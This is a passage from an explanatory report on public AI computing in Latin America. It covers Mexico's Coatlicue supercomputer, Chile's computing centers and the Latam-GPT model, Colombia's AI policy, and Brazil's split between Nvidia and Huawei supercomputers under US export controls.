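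The budget does not show how the government will pay for Coatlicue. For 2027, the government proposed a little more than 4.3 billion pesos for all of ATDT, an increase of 8.8 percent, according to Guarneros Olmos (2026), in *Hacienda aumentaría 8.8% el presupuesto para digitalizar tus trámites*. That implies roughly 4 billion in 2026, although the exact figure depends on how the finance ministry adjusted for inflation. Neither total shows how much, if anything, is for Coatlicue, but both are smaller than the machine's price. Even if the government spread the payments over two years, each year's 3 billion pesos would equal about 70 percent of ATDT's proposed 2027 budget.

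Other parts of the government could pay instead. El Economista's *Paquete Económico 2027* (2026) puts proposed federal spending on science, technology and innovation at 193 billion pesos, enough to cover the project. Two state development banks, Nafin and Bancomext, have advisers on Coatlicue's technical committee, which might mean the government is considering loans, but Secihti has not announced any.

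American chip companies have shown interest. Two days after the announcement, El Economista ran a headline saying that Intel wanted to take part. AMD signed a memorandum with Secihti on training, research and supercomputing, and its announcement mentions Coatlicue as an example of Mexico's ambitions. The memorandum provides for workshops and knowledge exchange, but it does not include a chip order or require the government to choose AMD in a later open tender.

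### A country that builds AI servers

Mexico is unusual in that it both buys and makes AI servers. The Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn announced in October 2024 that it was building a large plant in Mexico to assemble Nvidia's GB200, which combines conventional processors with B200-generation GPUs. Factories like this mainly supply American data centers. The chips arrive from Asia, workers assemble and test the servers, and trucks take them across the border.

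Assembly in Mexico gives the Mexican government no special right to the finished servers. US export controls still apply to the chips inside them. The January 2025 rule would have led to a strange result:

| Step | Under the January 2025 rule as written |
|---|---|
| A private manufacturer brings chips into Mexico | An exception allowed it, without using Mexico's limit |
| The manufacturer ships the finished server to Texas | No license, since the United States is not a foreign destination |
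| The manufacturer sells the same server to ATDT in Mexico City | License, with the chips counted against Mexico's limit |

The small-order exception would not have helped, because it did not cover sales within Mexico. The ATDT might have had to wait for US permission to buy GPUs from a Mexican factory while that factory shipped thousands of them to Texas.

Because BIS never enforced that rule, ATDT could have bought a locally assembled server without a US license, at least until mid-2026. Local assembly might have reduced shipping costs and sped up repairs, but Mexico would still have depended on Nvidia or AMD to allocate the chips, and large American customers order far more than ATDT would.

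The North American trade agreement, the USMCA, does not solve this problem. It lets each member take measures to protect what it considers its essential security, so the United States could impose chip controls on Mexico without leaving the agreement. The three governments had to begin a joint review of the agreement in July 2026. Stricter rules on the origin of server components could affect Mexican factories' sales to the United States but would not change whether ATDT needed a license. It is unclear whether the negotiators have discussed AI chips.

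There is also little reason to think US export policy led Mexico to plan Coatlicue. Secihti's announcements of the Barcelona memorandum, the supercomputer and the technical committee all refer to sovereignty, but none mentions US chip controls. Officials said the country needed more computing power for science, public services and disaster prevention, and they wanted to train Mexicans to run the machine. Mexico also faced no US limit when Sheinbaum's government announced the project. The controls could still influence the government's choice of supplier, which it has not made public.

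### Cost, water, power and staff

Responding to doubts about the price, Merino said he expects the computer to pay for itself very quickly, Vocero reported. The main hope is extra tax revenue. Pérez said Coatlicue would search 41 billion invoices for fraud. This could work, since even a small reduction in evasion might bring in more than 6 billion pesos. But the Barcelona project is already doing related work on someone else's computer, so the government should be able to find out how much money the method recovers before it pays for its own computer.

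Running costs are harder to judge. MareNostrum 5's GPU section uses 4.1 megawatts during the standard speed test, according to Vicente. A machine with 14,480 similar GPUs would need about 13 megawatts, not counting the rest of the computer or most of the cooling. Newer chips generally use more power each. Pérez said CFE and Cenace are helping to guarantee the supply, but he did not give the amount of power or its cost.

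The choice of Zacatenco is hard to reconcile with the government's own criteria. Officials had wanted a site with water, energy, good network connections and little earthquake risk, according to Mexico News Daily. Mexico City has good connections, but it also has water shortages and strong earthquakes. Earthquake risk varies greatly with the ground under a building, which is one reason for the soil studies. Putting the machine near IPN and Cinvestav would make it easier to find engineers and students to work on it, and that may have outweighed the drawbacks.

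Coatlicue's water use will depend on its cooling system, which the government has not described in its main announcements. UNAM plans to cool its new cluster with a liquid system that uses no water, and says this will also reduce maintenance for ten years. Coatlicue's designers have not yet said publicly whether the same approach would suit a machine about a hundred times as fast.

TecnetOne's *Coatlicue* (2025) argues that Mexico lacks the data, skilled people and infrastructure to use the machine well. TecnetOne is a technology vendor and its blog is a weak source, but the slow start of Yuca, the University of Sonora's cluster, supports part of the concern. The government's answer is to train staff in Barcelona before the computer arrives. IPN has also assigned two specialists from its computing research center, Marco Antonio Ramírez Salinas and Luis Alfonso Villa Vargas, to coordinate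 technical work. These are sensible first steps, and the delay at least gives the staff more time to prepare.

Critics have also raised questions about management, transparency and possible surveillance, according to Aztec Reports' *Coatlicue* (2025). The surveillance concern is reasonable because the computer would process tax and health records and the navy has an adviser on the technical committee. Secihti says the committee will help ensure information security and the efficient use of public money. Its members come from ministries, public universities and public research centers. In November 2025 the ministry had promised a governing council that would include scientists and private companies. The council might provide more outside scrutiny if the government creates it as a separate body.

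## Chile's and Colombia's smaller machines, shared models and rented capacity

Chile and Colombia planned public computers far smaller than Mexico's Coatlicue. In Chile, President Gabriel Boric's government funded two AI computing centers at a few million dollars each, and the University of Tarapacá planned another machine in the northern city of Arica. The National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) intended to use the Arica machine for Latam-GPT, a language model for the whole region, but trained the first version on rented American servers. The Arica center was still only a project in December 2026. Colombia's 2025 AI policy is broader, but its entire budget is about a third of Coatlicue's.

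### Chile's public computing centers

Chile published a national AI policy in 2021 and updated it in 2024. According to *Poder de cómputo, la traba para desarrollar la inteligencia artificial* (Sciaraffia and Pinto, 2026), the policy calls computing power an "enabling condition" for AI. The national data center plan of December 2024 deals mainly with private investment, including where companies should build and how they get permits, so any chips it attracts would mostly belong to cloud companies.

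In November 2024 Corfo, Chile's state development agency, invited proposals for AI supercomputing centers and offered up to $7 million for each from lithium revenue, Mediabanco (2024) reported. President Boric announced two winners in June 2025. Each was to receive 7 billion pesos (about $7.4 million), according to Inria Chile (2025), the local branch of a French research institute and a member of both winning groups.

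| | SCAI-Lab | CSIAA |
|---|---|---|
| Site | University of Chile, Santiago | A commercial data center in Viña del Mar |
| Led by | University of Chile, with CENIA and others | The company Tecnoera, with two universities |
| Main purpose | Training large models | Running finished models for companies, universities and public bodies |

The division of labor is sensible because training a large model occupies many chips for weeks, while two Nvidia H200s can run a finished model with 70 billion parameters, which takes up about 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter.

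SCAI-Lab's host, the National Laboratory for High Performance Computing, has very little AI hardware of its own. Its machine Leftraru Epu has 12 AMD MI210 chips, according to the University of Chile's Center for Mathematical Modeling (CMM). Together they have about as much total processing performance (TPP) as two H100s. When Leftraru Epu was installed, the laboratory's director, Ginés Guerrero, said Chile was still far from meeting its computing needs, especially in AI.

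Progress since the awards has been slow. Centro Nacional Talasa, a $10 million project in Viña del Mar, appointed its first chief executive in November 2026 and said it would reserve part of its capacity for the state, according to Olmos (2026) in *Centro de supercómputo de IA en Viña del Mar*. Talasa is probably CSIAA under a new name, since both are AI computing centers in Viña del Mar. If so, the project appointed its chief executive two years after Corfo's invitation.

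SCAI-Lab's status is less clear. In July 2026 the computer maker Lenovo became a "strategic partner" of SCAI-Lab's host laboratory and agreed to provide AMD-based equipment, according to MADBOXPC's *Lenovo fortalece la supercomputación del NLHPC para impulsar la investigación científica* (2026). That equipment may or may not be for SCAI-Lab.

Chile came first in the 2026 Latin American AI Index but has only 2.1 percent of the region's GPUs, according to *Chile lidera por cuarta vez el Índice Latinoamericano de IA* (Nogales, 2026). The index also includes a warning that the country lacks "sovereign" high-performance computing for AI. CENIA helps write the index and would benefit from more public computers, but the small size of Chile's existing machines supports the warning.

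### The Arica project

The University of Tarapacá's supercomputer was supposed to be ready before Latam-GPT launched. According to Energy Magazine, an early plan had the model launching in June 2025, with the university's supercomputing center storing and analyzing the data. When the model came out in February 2026, Digital Watch's *Latam-GPT signals new AI ambition in Latin America* said that later versions would run on a new supercomputer at the university, with millions of dollars in regional funding. On December 6, 2026, Cooperativa's radio program *Congreso Futuro* (2026) interviewed the university's David Laroze about a "project to install" a high-performance computing center in Arica.

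The only available price, $4.5 million to $5 million, comes from *Chile Launches Latam-GPT, Open-Source AI Model Built for Latin America*, on the news aggregator Particle.news. It is unclear which chips the university wants or who would supply them.

A related grant application gives an idea of what the money could buy. In March 2025 CENIA asked Chile's research agency to fund three Lenovo servers with eight Nvidia H200s each (Devia Manriquez, 2025, *Foundational Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (FAIRR)*). The servers would go to the Catholic University's campus in Santiago, but Tarapacá was a partner and Laroze was one of the researchers. It is unclear whether the agency approved the grant.

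The application lists the servers at 815 million pesos before tax, or about $870,000. That is roughly $36,000 per chip, compared with about $45,000 for Brazil's Santos Dumont upgrade, where the price included more of the surrounding equipment. At those prices, the Arica budget would buy between 100 and 140 H200s.

Lenovo is a Chinese company with a second headquarters in North Carolina. If Chile chose it, the country would still depend on American technology, because the AI chips in these machines come from Nvidia or AMD. The choice could also raise the question of whether the US license requirement for companies headquartered in China covers Lenovo's servers for Chile. The supplier would have to get any approval needed, and the university would only need to check that it had.

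### How CENIA built Latam-GPT

CENIA coordinates Latam-GPT. Chile and 15 other countries back the project, according to Latin America Reports' *Latam GPT* (2026), and more than 50 institutions contribute. CENIA and its partners collected more than eight terabytes of data, mainly in Spanish and Portuguese. The data includes court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia, according to Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty*.

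In the slide deck *Latam GPT*, Florez (2026), the head of the model's initial training, explains the technical case for the project. Latin American names and dialect terms are so rare in the web pages developers usually train on that a model can't learn much about them. Adding regional sources, and giving them more weight, should help.

CENIA built its model on Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter model that the American company Meta had already trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). CENIA trained it further on another 300 billion tokens, about 2 percent of what Meta had used. The regional data and tests were designed in Latin America but the underlying Llama model was not, although Convergencia Latina's *How Latam-GPT was built, the LLM made by and for Latin America* (2026) describes the model as designed entirely in the region.

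This approach saved a great deal of computing. A standard rule of thumb puts the number of operations in a training run at six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. Florez uses it to compare the two options:

| | Further training of Llama | Training a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 300 billion | 2 trillion |
| Operations | 1.26 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| Estimated time on 128 H200s | 6 days | 39 days |
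| Estimated cost | $360,000 | $1.2 million |

The times look much too short. Finishing the run in six days on 128 H200s would require each chip to sustain about 1,900 trillion operations per second, nearly twice its theoretical 16-bit speed without sparsity. At 40 percent of that speed, a more typical rate in practice, the run would take about 29 days on 128 chips or two weeks on 256. The $360,000 cost estimate fits this slower pace better, since it works out to about $4 per chip per hour over 29 days, a plausible cloud price, but almost $20 over six days.

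Further training can also make a model lose knowledge it already had. In one of the team's tests, the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 73 to 63 percent. In response, the team tried making smaller adjustments to the model at each step and mixing science and mathematics texts back into the training data.

The team built two tests of regional knowledge. Choclo has 200,000 questions and answers generated from Wikidata, a public database. Trueque has about 2,000 that the team collected from Latin American users of a chat service over six months. Trueque is probably the better guide to what people want to know. It is unclear how much the released model improves on Llama 3.1 in either test. Results from outside the project would be more convincing because CENIA developed both the model and the tests.

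Boric launched Latam-GPT on February 10, 2026. He said the region was now "at the table" and not "on the menu", according to SpaceDaily's *Latam-GPT* (2026). CENIA released it as code, data and files for developers to adapt, not as a ready-to-use rival to ChatGPT.

### What renting from Amazon meant

CENIA trained the first version on Amazon Web Services (AWS) with about $550,000 in funding, according to Particle.news. Access Partnership's *Launch of the First Open Large Language Model for Latin America* (2026) reported that AWS and the regional development bank CAF helped present the model. It is unclear how much of the computing Amazon donated or discounted.

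Renting let CENIA train the model without waiting for Arica or importing chips. Even under the January 2025 rule, chips in an American company's data center would not have counted against Chile's national limit. But when the rental ended, Chile had no computer to train new versions of the model, so each one would need more money or another agreement with a cloud company.

CENIA's dependence on Meta is less serious than its dependence on Amazon. Meta has published Llama 3.1's weights, so CENIA can keep a copy and go on using it under Meta's license, but it can use Amazon's chips only while Amazon provides access.

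Whether Arica would be a better deal than renting depends on how heavily it is used. A machine with 120 H200s could repeat the Latam-GPT run in about a month. Renting that many chips all year at $4 per chip per hour would cost about $4.2 million, so the university could recover the purchase price in little more than a year if researchers used the machine continuously. If they used it a quarter of the time, it would take four or five years, and by then the chips would be well behind the newest ones. Electricity and staff would lengthen both periods.

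### A new government in Chile

José Antonio Kast succeeded Boric in March 2026. Boric had presented Latam-GPT and the computing centers as steps toward technological sovereignty. Kast's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, has put more effort into agreements with foreign AI companies, most of them American, though the Viña del Mar project has continued.

In May her ministry linked a meeting with Nvidia in Silicon Valley to the installation of an "AI Fabric" in Chile. Nvidia replied that it did not build such facilities anywhere and had no special plans for the country, according to *Nvidia aclara que no instalará una fábrica de IA en Chile* (Ortega, 2026).

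On November 16 Lincolao signed a memorandum with OpenAI to train civil servants and promote AI in public services. The first stage is free, but public bodies will have to pay for specific projects, according to El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026). The minister says the memorandum does not commit Chile to buy services or share data, and that any later purchase would go to tender. The agreement would give officials access to OpenAI's models without adding chips to Chilean laboratories.

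Critics asked why the government had chosen OpenAI and how it would protect personal data. The comptroller general, who checks the legality of government acts, gave the ministry ten days to provide information. Lincolao answered that Chile was working with several partners to build its own abilities and would not depend on others' technology, according to CNN Chile's *Chile quiere jugar en las grandes ligas de la innovación global* (2026). His answer is hard to reconcile with an agreement whose main benefit is access to an American company's models.

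OpenAI says a US Commerce Department export program supported this agreement, apparently the one President Trump created in July 2025. The program promotes exports rather than restricting them, which suits a minister who wants quick access to the most advanced models. Its support for the agreement does not show that Chile rejected a Chinese offer or that the United States pressed it to do so.

### Colombia's policy and its planned data centers

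Colombia's AI policy is CONPES 4144, named after the council of ministers that approved it in February 2025. It sets out 106 actions to 2030, at an estimated cost of about 479 billion pesos (roughly $115 million). The actions cover six areas: ethics and governance, data and infrastructure, research, skills, risk reduction, and the use of AI by companies and public bodies.

That leaves little for hardware. Spread over six years, the whole budget is about $19 million a year. If a sixth of the total went to computers, it would buy roughly 430 to 530 H200s at the prices in Chile and Brazil. That would make a useful national research machine, but a small fraction of what Mexico has announced for Coatlicue. A CONPES document also does not release money, so ministries have to find it in their annual budgets.

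The policy's most ambitious computing project was the plan for three data centers with the United Arab Emirates. It is unclear how large they would be, who would own the chips, or whether the project was still active in late 2026. President Gustavo Petro, whose government wrote the policy, left office that August. The new government could withhold funding from the plan without formally canceling it, but it is unclear what it has decided.

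There is also no good evidence that Colombia prefers either Chinese or American chips. Petro's government joined China's Belt and Road infrastructure program in May 2025, which might have made Chinese suppliers more welcome. But Colombia chose an Emirati partner, and American hardware would be more likely if that partner were a company like G42, an Emirati AI company that had removed its Huawei equipment to get Nvidia chips.

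### Why the quotas mattered so little

The estimates below compare the Chilean projects with the January 2025 rule, which would have let each buyer import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license. CENIA's estimate uses the number of chips in its application. The others assume that each project spends its whole budget on H200 servers at $36,000 to $45,000 per chip.

| Project | Budget | H200s | Share of one buyer's annual allowance |
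|---|---|---|---|
| CENIA's application | $0.87 million | 24 | 1.4% |
| Arica | $4.5–5 million | 100–140 | 6–8% |
| SCAI-Lab | $7.4 million | 160–210 | 10–12% |
| Viña del Mar | $10 million | 220–280 | 13–16% |

All four together would have used less than 40 percent of a single buyer's allowance, so the quantity would not have required a license even if BIS had treated the entire Chilean state as one buyer.

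The timing also counts against the quotas as an explanation. BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, before Boric announced the winners of Corfo's competition, so no US limit applied while the Viña del Mar center spent more than a year without a chief executive. CENIA applied for its 24 chips in March 2025, when the limits were still due to take effect. The equipment section of its application covers price, site, maintenance and training, but not export licensing.

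The January 2025 rule could still have added paperwork. A Chilean company, Emtec, won the bid to install Leftraru Epu. If Emtec had imported H200 servers and resold them to the university, the sale would have needed a license, however small, because the rule's small-order exception did not cover local resales. The university could have avoided this by buying from the manufacturer, but it would have had to write its tender with that in mind.

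Limited funding is the best-supported explanation for the small size of the plans. CEPAL, the United Nations economic commission for Latin America, finds that the region produces 6.6 percent of the world's output but receives only 1.12 percent of AI investment. Chile's projects are small because they have small budgets, and Chile divided the money among several sites. One $20 million machine could train larger models than three smaller ones at separate sites, but spreading them out gives more regions access and local expertise.

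There is also reasonable evidence of a staffing problem. CEPAL reports that Latin America has been losing AI specialists faster since 2022. In its application, CENIA named only one person to be trained to run its servers. At Chile's science ministry, two undersecretaries left within about six months of each other in 2026 after disagreements with Lincolao, the second after weeks of argument over staff dismissals. A shortage of staff would make any project harder to manage, though none of this proves that it delayed a particular computer.

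Electricity is a weaker explanation for these machines. CENIA's 24 chips and their servers would need perhaps 35 kilowatts, and CENIA states in its application that the building needs no alterations. Even if the Viña del Mar center spent all its money on H200s, it would probably use less than half a megawatt. Power matters much more for large commercial data centers.

Colombia's three data centers may be the exception. An Emirati company could not have used the route reserved for American and allied cloud companies, so it would have needed either ordinary licenses, which counted toward Colombia's national limit, or separate approval for its operations in Colombia. Very large centers could have reached the limit, but it is impossible to say whether these would have without knowing their size.

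The calculation is different for a private project on a commercial scale, such as one proposed in Argentina. In October 2025 OpenAI and Sur Energy signed a letter of intent for a data center of up to 500 megawatts, costing up to $25 billion. President Javier Milei's government backed it and offers tax breaks for large investments, but the state would not own the computers. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, the full site could hold more than 300,000 H100s, over six times Argentina's national limit under the January 2025 rule. Under that rule, only a very large approved cloud company could have installed that many. The letter does not oblige either company to build, and it is unclear whether the project had gone beyond that stage by December 2026.

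## Brazil's decision to buy from both American and Chinese suppliers

In August 2026 Brazil's government replaced the single AI supercomputer in its 2024 plan with two projects. Officials expect the first to be a machine with Nvidia chips. The second is a computing center in Rio de Janeiro state, developed with the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek. The government said it did not want to depend on one company or country, but it did not mention US export controls in its reported statements. At the time, an ordinary public buyer in Brazil could still order American chips without a license. By mid-November the government had not bought the first machine and was still discussing the terms of the Chinese project.

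### How one machine became two

Brazil had been discussing AI with China for more than a year. The two governments signed a memorandum on it in May 2025. Huawei said it was interested in supplying data centers, and the science ministry (MCTI) and the state technology company Serpro signed a protocol with iFlytek, a company best known for speech recognition. Such documents usually name areas for cooperation and leave prices and quantities to later contracts, so they show that Brazil was considering Chinese partners but not that it had decided to buy from them.

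In July 2026 Brazil also signed the founding document of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. *RN vai abrigar supercomputador brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* (Vilela, 2026) reports that the organization wants to develop global AI governance through open-source models that anyone can adapt. Such models can run on American or Chinese chips, so joining did not commit Brazil to either.

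The change of plan became public on August 12. Science Minister Luciana Santos said the government had rewritten its AI plan to buy two of the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, one American and one Chinese, according to The Brazilian Report's *Brazil to order two supercomputers, one from each superpower*. The machines would cost more than R$2 billion, according to Meio News' *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores*. In the 2024 version of the plan, the government had promised one machine in the top five for R$1.8 billion.

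President Lula announced the details on August 20 in Macaíba, near the northeastern city of Natal, where the first machine is to stand:

| | Machine expected to use Nvidia chips | Project with Huawei and iFlytek |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Technology park in Macaíba, Rio Grande do Norte | Rio de Janeiro state |
| Responsible body | LNCC, the national scientific computing laboratory | RNP, the national research and education network |
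| Budget | About R$1 billion | R$1.276 billion over five years |
| Announced speed | 7,200 petaflops | None |
| Main use | AI research and development by universities, companies and governments | Language models, especially in Portuguese |
| Planned start | End of 2027 | July 2027 |

The government presented the package as a way to spread its risks, but the Chinese project had changed since August 12, when Santos described it as a top-ten supercomputer. Eight days later, the government described it as "supercomputing infrastructure" combined with research, training and software, and gave a speed and world ranking only for the Macaíba machine. Rio may still get a very large computer, but the government did not promise one in the later announcement.

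Two smaller initiatives address long-term dependence. The Eldorado Institute, a research center in Campinas, will work with partners in Barcelona on chips that use RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor carries out, which anyone can use without paying for it. Vilela reports that development could take 10 to 15 years, so this work cannot supply chips for either of the 2027 projects.

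The other initiative is the Brazilian Cloud, a public-private alternative to the large foreign companies that store and process data. Serpro, the development bank BNDES, the public management ministry and an industrial development agency agreed to design it. Like the government cloud in the 2024 plan, it mainly concerns who controls the data.

### Why the reported totals differ

Press reports put the August package at R$2.2, R$2.3 or R$2.5 billion. The first two figures describe the same pair of projects with different rounding:

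| Reported total | Likely calculation |
|---|---|
| R$2.2 billion | R$959 million in the Macaíba tender + R$1,276 million for Rio = R$2,235 million |
| R$2.3 billion | About R$1 billion + about R$1.3 billion |
| R$2.5 billion | The same two projects plus about R$200 million more, not itemized |

Diário de Notícias' *Brasil anuncia pacote de 375 milhões para desenvolver IA e supercomputador* gives the lowest total for the package, and the Reuters reporter Ayres gives the middle one, equal to $444 million. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN* (2026) gives the highest. It says the second part of the package covers advanced computing and chip development, so the extra R$200 million or so may be for the RISC-V work, the cloud or another small item, but the newspaper's summary does not confirm this.

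FNDCT, the national science fund, is funding both projects and will release the money in stages. Folha's *IA chinesa avança no Brasil com preço da nuvem 40% menor* (2026) reports that the Rio money came from a surplus in the supercomputer budget. The original 2024 budget of R$1.8 billion was too small for this, since subtracting R$959 million leaves R$841 million, R$435 million less than Rio needs. The ministry must have increased the budget or found the difference elsewhere.

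In effect, the government now plans to spend a little over half the original amount on the machine with American chips, and more than that on a project with Chinese partners. The staged payments also make it easy to change course. The Next Web's *Brazil is building two AI supercomputers, one Chinese and one American* (2026) notes that the government could slow either project without formally canceling it.

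### What the Chinese partners would supply

Huawei is to lead the construction of an "advanced computing campus" for RNP, according to Folha. RNP is a nonprofit that works for the science ministry and runs the network linking Brazil's universities and research institutes. The government has given much more detail about the campus's purpose than about what it will contain.

The chip has not been named, but it is likely to come from Huawei's own Ascend line, since US controls prevent Huawei from freely buying Nvidia's advanced chips. The Ascend 910C, introduced in 2025, does roughly 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about four-fifths as many as Nvidia's H100. Huawei may have a newer model to offer by the time RNP orders.

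With no chip or speed specified, the system's size can only be estimated from its budget. If the 7,200 petaflops in Macaíba are 16-bit operations, matching them would take about 9,000 Ascend 910Cs. If they are 4-bit operations, about 2,250 would provide the same total processing performance. RNP's R$1.276 billion (about $246 million) works out to $27,000 per chip for the larger system and $110,000 for the smaller. Brazil and Chile have budgeted or paid $36,000 to $45,000 per Nvidia chip, including servers, but Huawei's price for RNP is not public. RNP could therefore probably afford the smaller system, while the larger one would require a price well below those Nvidia figures. The same budget also has to cover research, training and software over five years.

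The computer's ownership is also unclear. RNP would carry out the project with public money, which suggests that RNP or another public body would own the computer. Huawei could instead keep the equipment and provide computing as a service, which would give Brazil much less control. In a statement quoted by Diário de Notícias, the government promised technology transfer, joint research, professional training and a "sovereign software stack". The partners also intend to develop a Brazilian large language model.

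"Technology transfer" could mean anything from maintenance courses to chip designs. Sharing the source code of the software that runs the computer would help Brazilian engineers repair and improve it. Chip designs would in theory be worth more, but Brazil has no factory that could make such chips. Alcides Peron, a professor of international relations at the University of Campinas, told Folha that he thinks Brazil would struggle to find another partner willing to offer what Huawei did (*Compra de supercomputador de IA por Lula dependerá de aval*, 2026). His judgment is hard to check without the terms of the offer. Huawei's offer may be better, but in the Macaíba tender Brazil also asks other suppliers for measurable commitments to transfer technology, train Brazilians and help develop a national software stack, according to LNCC.

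There is also no good evidence of a signed final contract. Folha wrote in its November 16 summary that Huawei had "closed" a billion-real project with Lula, but the article quotes RNP as saying the memorandum of cooperation was still being adjusted. Three days later, Peron referred to the government's "contract" with Huawei. RNP is directly involved, so its description is the most reliable.

Reports also disagree about what starts in July 2027. Vilela and Forum Macao's *Brazil announces partnership with Chinese companies to develop artificial intelligence* (2026) both say operations should begin then, but Ayres says that is when the cooperation agreement starts. In that case, RNP might not have a working computer until well after July 2027. If operations are to begin that month, RNP had about eight months from mid-November to settle the terms, prepare a site and install the equipment. That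 might be possible for a first group of servers in an existing building, but it would be very fast for a new campus.

### The cost of two software systems

As The Next Web argues, two kinds of hardware require two software systems and two groups of engineers. It also says there is no way to pool the machines, but some work moves between chips much more easily than the article implies.

Most researchers describe a neural network in a toolkit such as PyTorch, which breaks the description into standard operations and calls a ready-made routine for each one. These routines belong to a software platform called CUDA on Nvidia chips and to Huawei's equivalent, CANN, on Ascend chips. PyTorch reaches CANN through an adapter. The same program may run on both types of chip after a few changes if CANN has every routine the network needs. Otherwise, an engineer has to write the missing routine or redesign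 part of the network.

| Part of an AI project | Work needed to move it from Nvidia to Huawei |
|---|---|
| Training data | Copying |
| Finished model | Copying, sometimes with a change of number format |
| Ordinary PyTorch program | Small changes and testing |
| Routines written specially for Nvidia chips | Rewriting |
| Setup for training on thousands of chips | New communication software, then adjustment for speed |

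Large training runs are the hardest to move between different manufacturers' chips. Each manufacturer has its own software for passing partial results between chips. The chips may also round numbers differently or add them in a different order. These small differences can build up over weeks of training, so the team has to check that the model is still learning properly. A program can also give the right answers on the new machine but run at only a fraction of the machine's potential speed.

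Having two systems might add a few weeks of testing for a ministry that wants to run a finished Portuguese chatbot. A university group with years of its own CUDA code could face months of work before it could use the Rio computer well. RNP would have some help from iFlytek, which says it trains its own language models on Huawei chips. That experience may be one reason to include it in the project.

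The lack of pooling matters less, because even two identical Nvidia machines in Macaíba and Rio could not efficiently share an ordinary large training run. The sites are about 2,000 kilometers apart, and a signal takes around ten milliseconds to travel that far through optical fiber. Brazil does lose the ability to move jobs freely from one queue to the other when one machine is full or under repair.

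Staffing could be the more lasting expense. LNCC has run Nvidia hardware for years, so its engineers would know much of the system in Macaíba. RNP's experience is in networks, so it would need people who can diagnose faults in Ascend chips, update CANN and help researchers adapt their programs. Huawei's employees would probably do much of this at first. If Brazilian staff never take over, the country would have replaced one form of dependence with dependence on Huawei's staff.

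The planned "sovereign" software stack could reduce these costs if it worked on both machines. Brazil could, for example, require both suppliers to support the same version of PyTorch and the same model formats, and ask them to run a common set of Portuguese-language models before it accepts the equipment. But each project has its own software requirement, and if the contractors work separately, Brazil may end up with two national stacks, each suited to one manufacturer's chips.

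### Would a second supplier protect Brazil from a cutoff?

A country that buys all its chips from one source can lose access to all of them at once. Buying from suppliers in two countries should preserve some capacity during a dispute with either. The Next Web calls this "insulation" and notes that the United States has repeatedly changed which Nvidia products companies can sell to which countries.

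How much protection Brazil gets depends on when and why the supply stops:

| Event | Immediate effect | What the other machine could do |
|---|---|---|
| The United States blocks the chips before delivery | Macaíba gets no American AI chips | Take over some work, if Rio is running and large enough |
| The United States stops exports after delivery | Macaíba keeps working, but repairs and expansion become harder | Take over gradually while researchers adapt their programs |
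| Huawei delivers late or sends fewer chips | Rio has less capacity | Train Portuguese models in Macaíba, at the expense of other users |
| The United States punishes Brazilian users of Huawei chips | Both sites may lose American parts, software or services | Rio could keep running its Huawei chips, if it does not need American parts |

A ban imposed after delivery would not stop installed chips from working. LNCC could keep a failing machine running for a while with parts from broken servers. This would give researchers time to move their most important work to Rio, provided the Rio computer existed and had spare capacity.

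Brazil would most need a second supplier if the first delivery never arrived, but at present it would have nothing to fall back on. Having two plans protects it against a refusal only once at least one of them has produced a working computer. The foundation handling the Macaíba purchase suspended the tender on October 29, which will probably delay the choice of supplier until 2027, according to *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027* (Queiroz, 2026). Rio has no announced delivery date for its chips.

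Even then, each site could only partly replace the other. Both systems are supposed to train large language models, so that work could move in either direction. But Macaíba is also meant to serve a wide range of companies, universities and public bodies, many of which will have software written for Nvidia chips. The Rio project has a narrower purpose and no published rules for outside users. Brazil would also have to keep some capacity free at one site to cover an emergency at the other, which is hard to justify while researchers are waiting for computing time.

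Chinese supply also has risks. Huawei's production has developed since early 2025, when the Biden administration thought China had few advanced chips to export, but a promise to build a campus does not guarantee that Brazil will get chips ahead of Chinese customers. The Chinese government could also restrict exports in a future dispute.

The insurance argument is weakest for the last event in the table, because buying from Huawei could make American officials more likely to refuse or limit the Nvidia sale. Peron expects Brazil to have to explain its arrangement with Huawei when it buys the other supercomputer. Bjorn Beam, a former CIA officer who works for the consultancy Arcano Research, told Folha that business with China could also cost Brazil future American investment. He said the White House favors members of Pax Silica, a US-aligned group that aims to limit China's access to the AI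 supply chain, and Brazil has not joined. These are predictions by two outside commentators, but they fit the long American effort to restrict Huawei.

A second supplier might still help Brazil negotiate. If American officials know that Brazil can turn to Huawei, they have a reason to approve the Nvidia machine and keep an American company in the market. But that knowledge could also lead them to demand stricter limits on who uses the machine. There is no public record of Brazilian officials using the Huawei project as leverage.

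The second supplier gives Brazil useful protection against a slow loss of spare parts and upgrades, but much less against a refusal in the next year or two. In return, Brazil gets a smaller American-designed machine than the original budget might have bought, and must pay for the extra software and staff. That could still be a reasonable choice for a government that expects its relations with Washington to remain unstable for a decade, but it is a poor choice for one that mainly wants the largest possible computer in 2027.

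### The legal risk of Huawei chips

As written, the US guidance of May 2025 would apply to RNP if it used Ascend chips. The Next Web noted in August that Brazil had not said whether the Huawei system would conflict with any US restriction.

RNP's main risk is losing American network equipment or software, which could disrupt both the AI project and the connections between universities and laboratories. The risk to LNCC is less direct because it would not own or run the Rio computer. That risk would grow if the two bodies shared equipment or if LNCC's staff helped maintain the Ascend chips.

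Even if Huawei's chips were lawful, its role in the Rio campus could require US approval. Huawei and iFlytek have been on the US Entity List since 2019, so suppliers generally need a license to send them American-controlled goods or technology. This could apply if Huawei bought American processors or network cards for the campus, or took delivery of them on RNP's behalf. Brazilian engineers would also have to be careful about giving either company controlled technical information from the Nvidia machine.

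Dividing the work between LNCC and RNP reduces these risks by keeping the sites and operators separate, though it is unclear whether the government divided it for this reason. Sharing one software team is among the best ways to control the cost of two systems, but the team would need strict rules about what its members could pass on.

### Was US export policy a reason?

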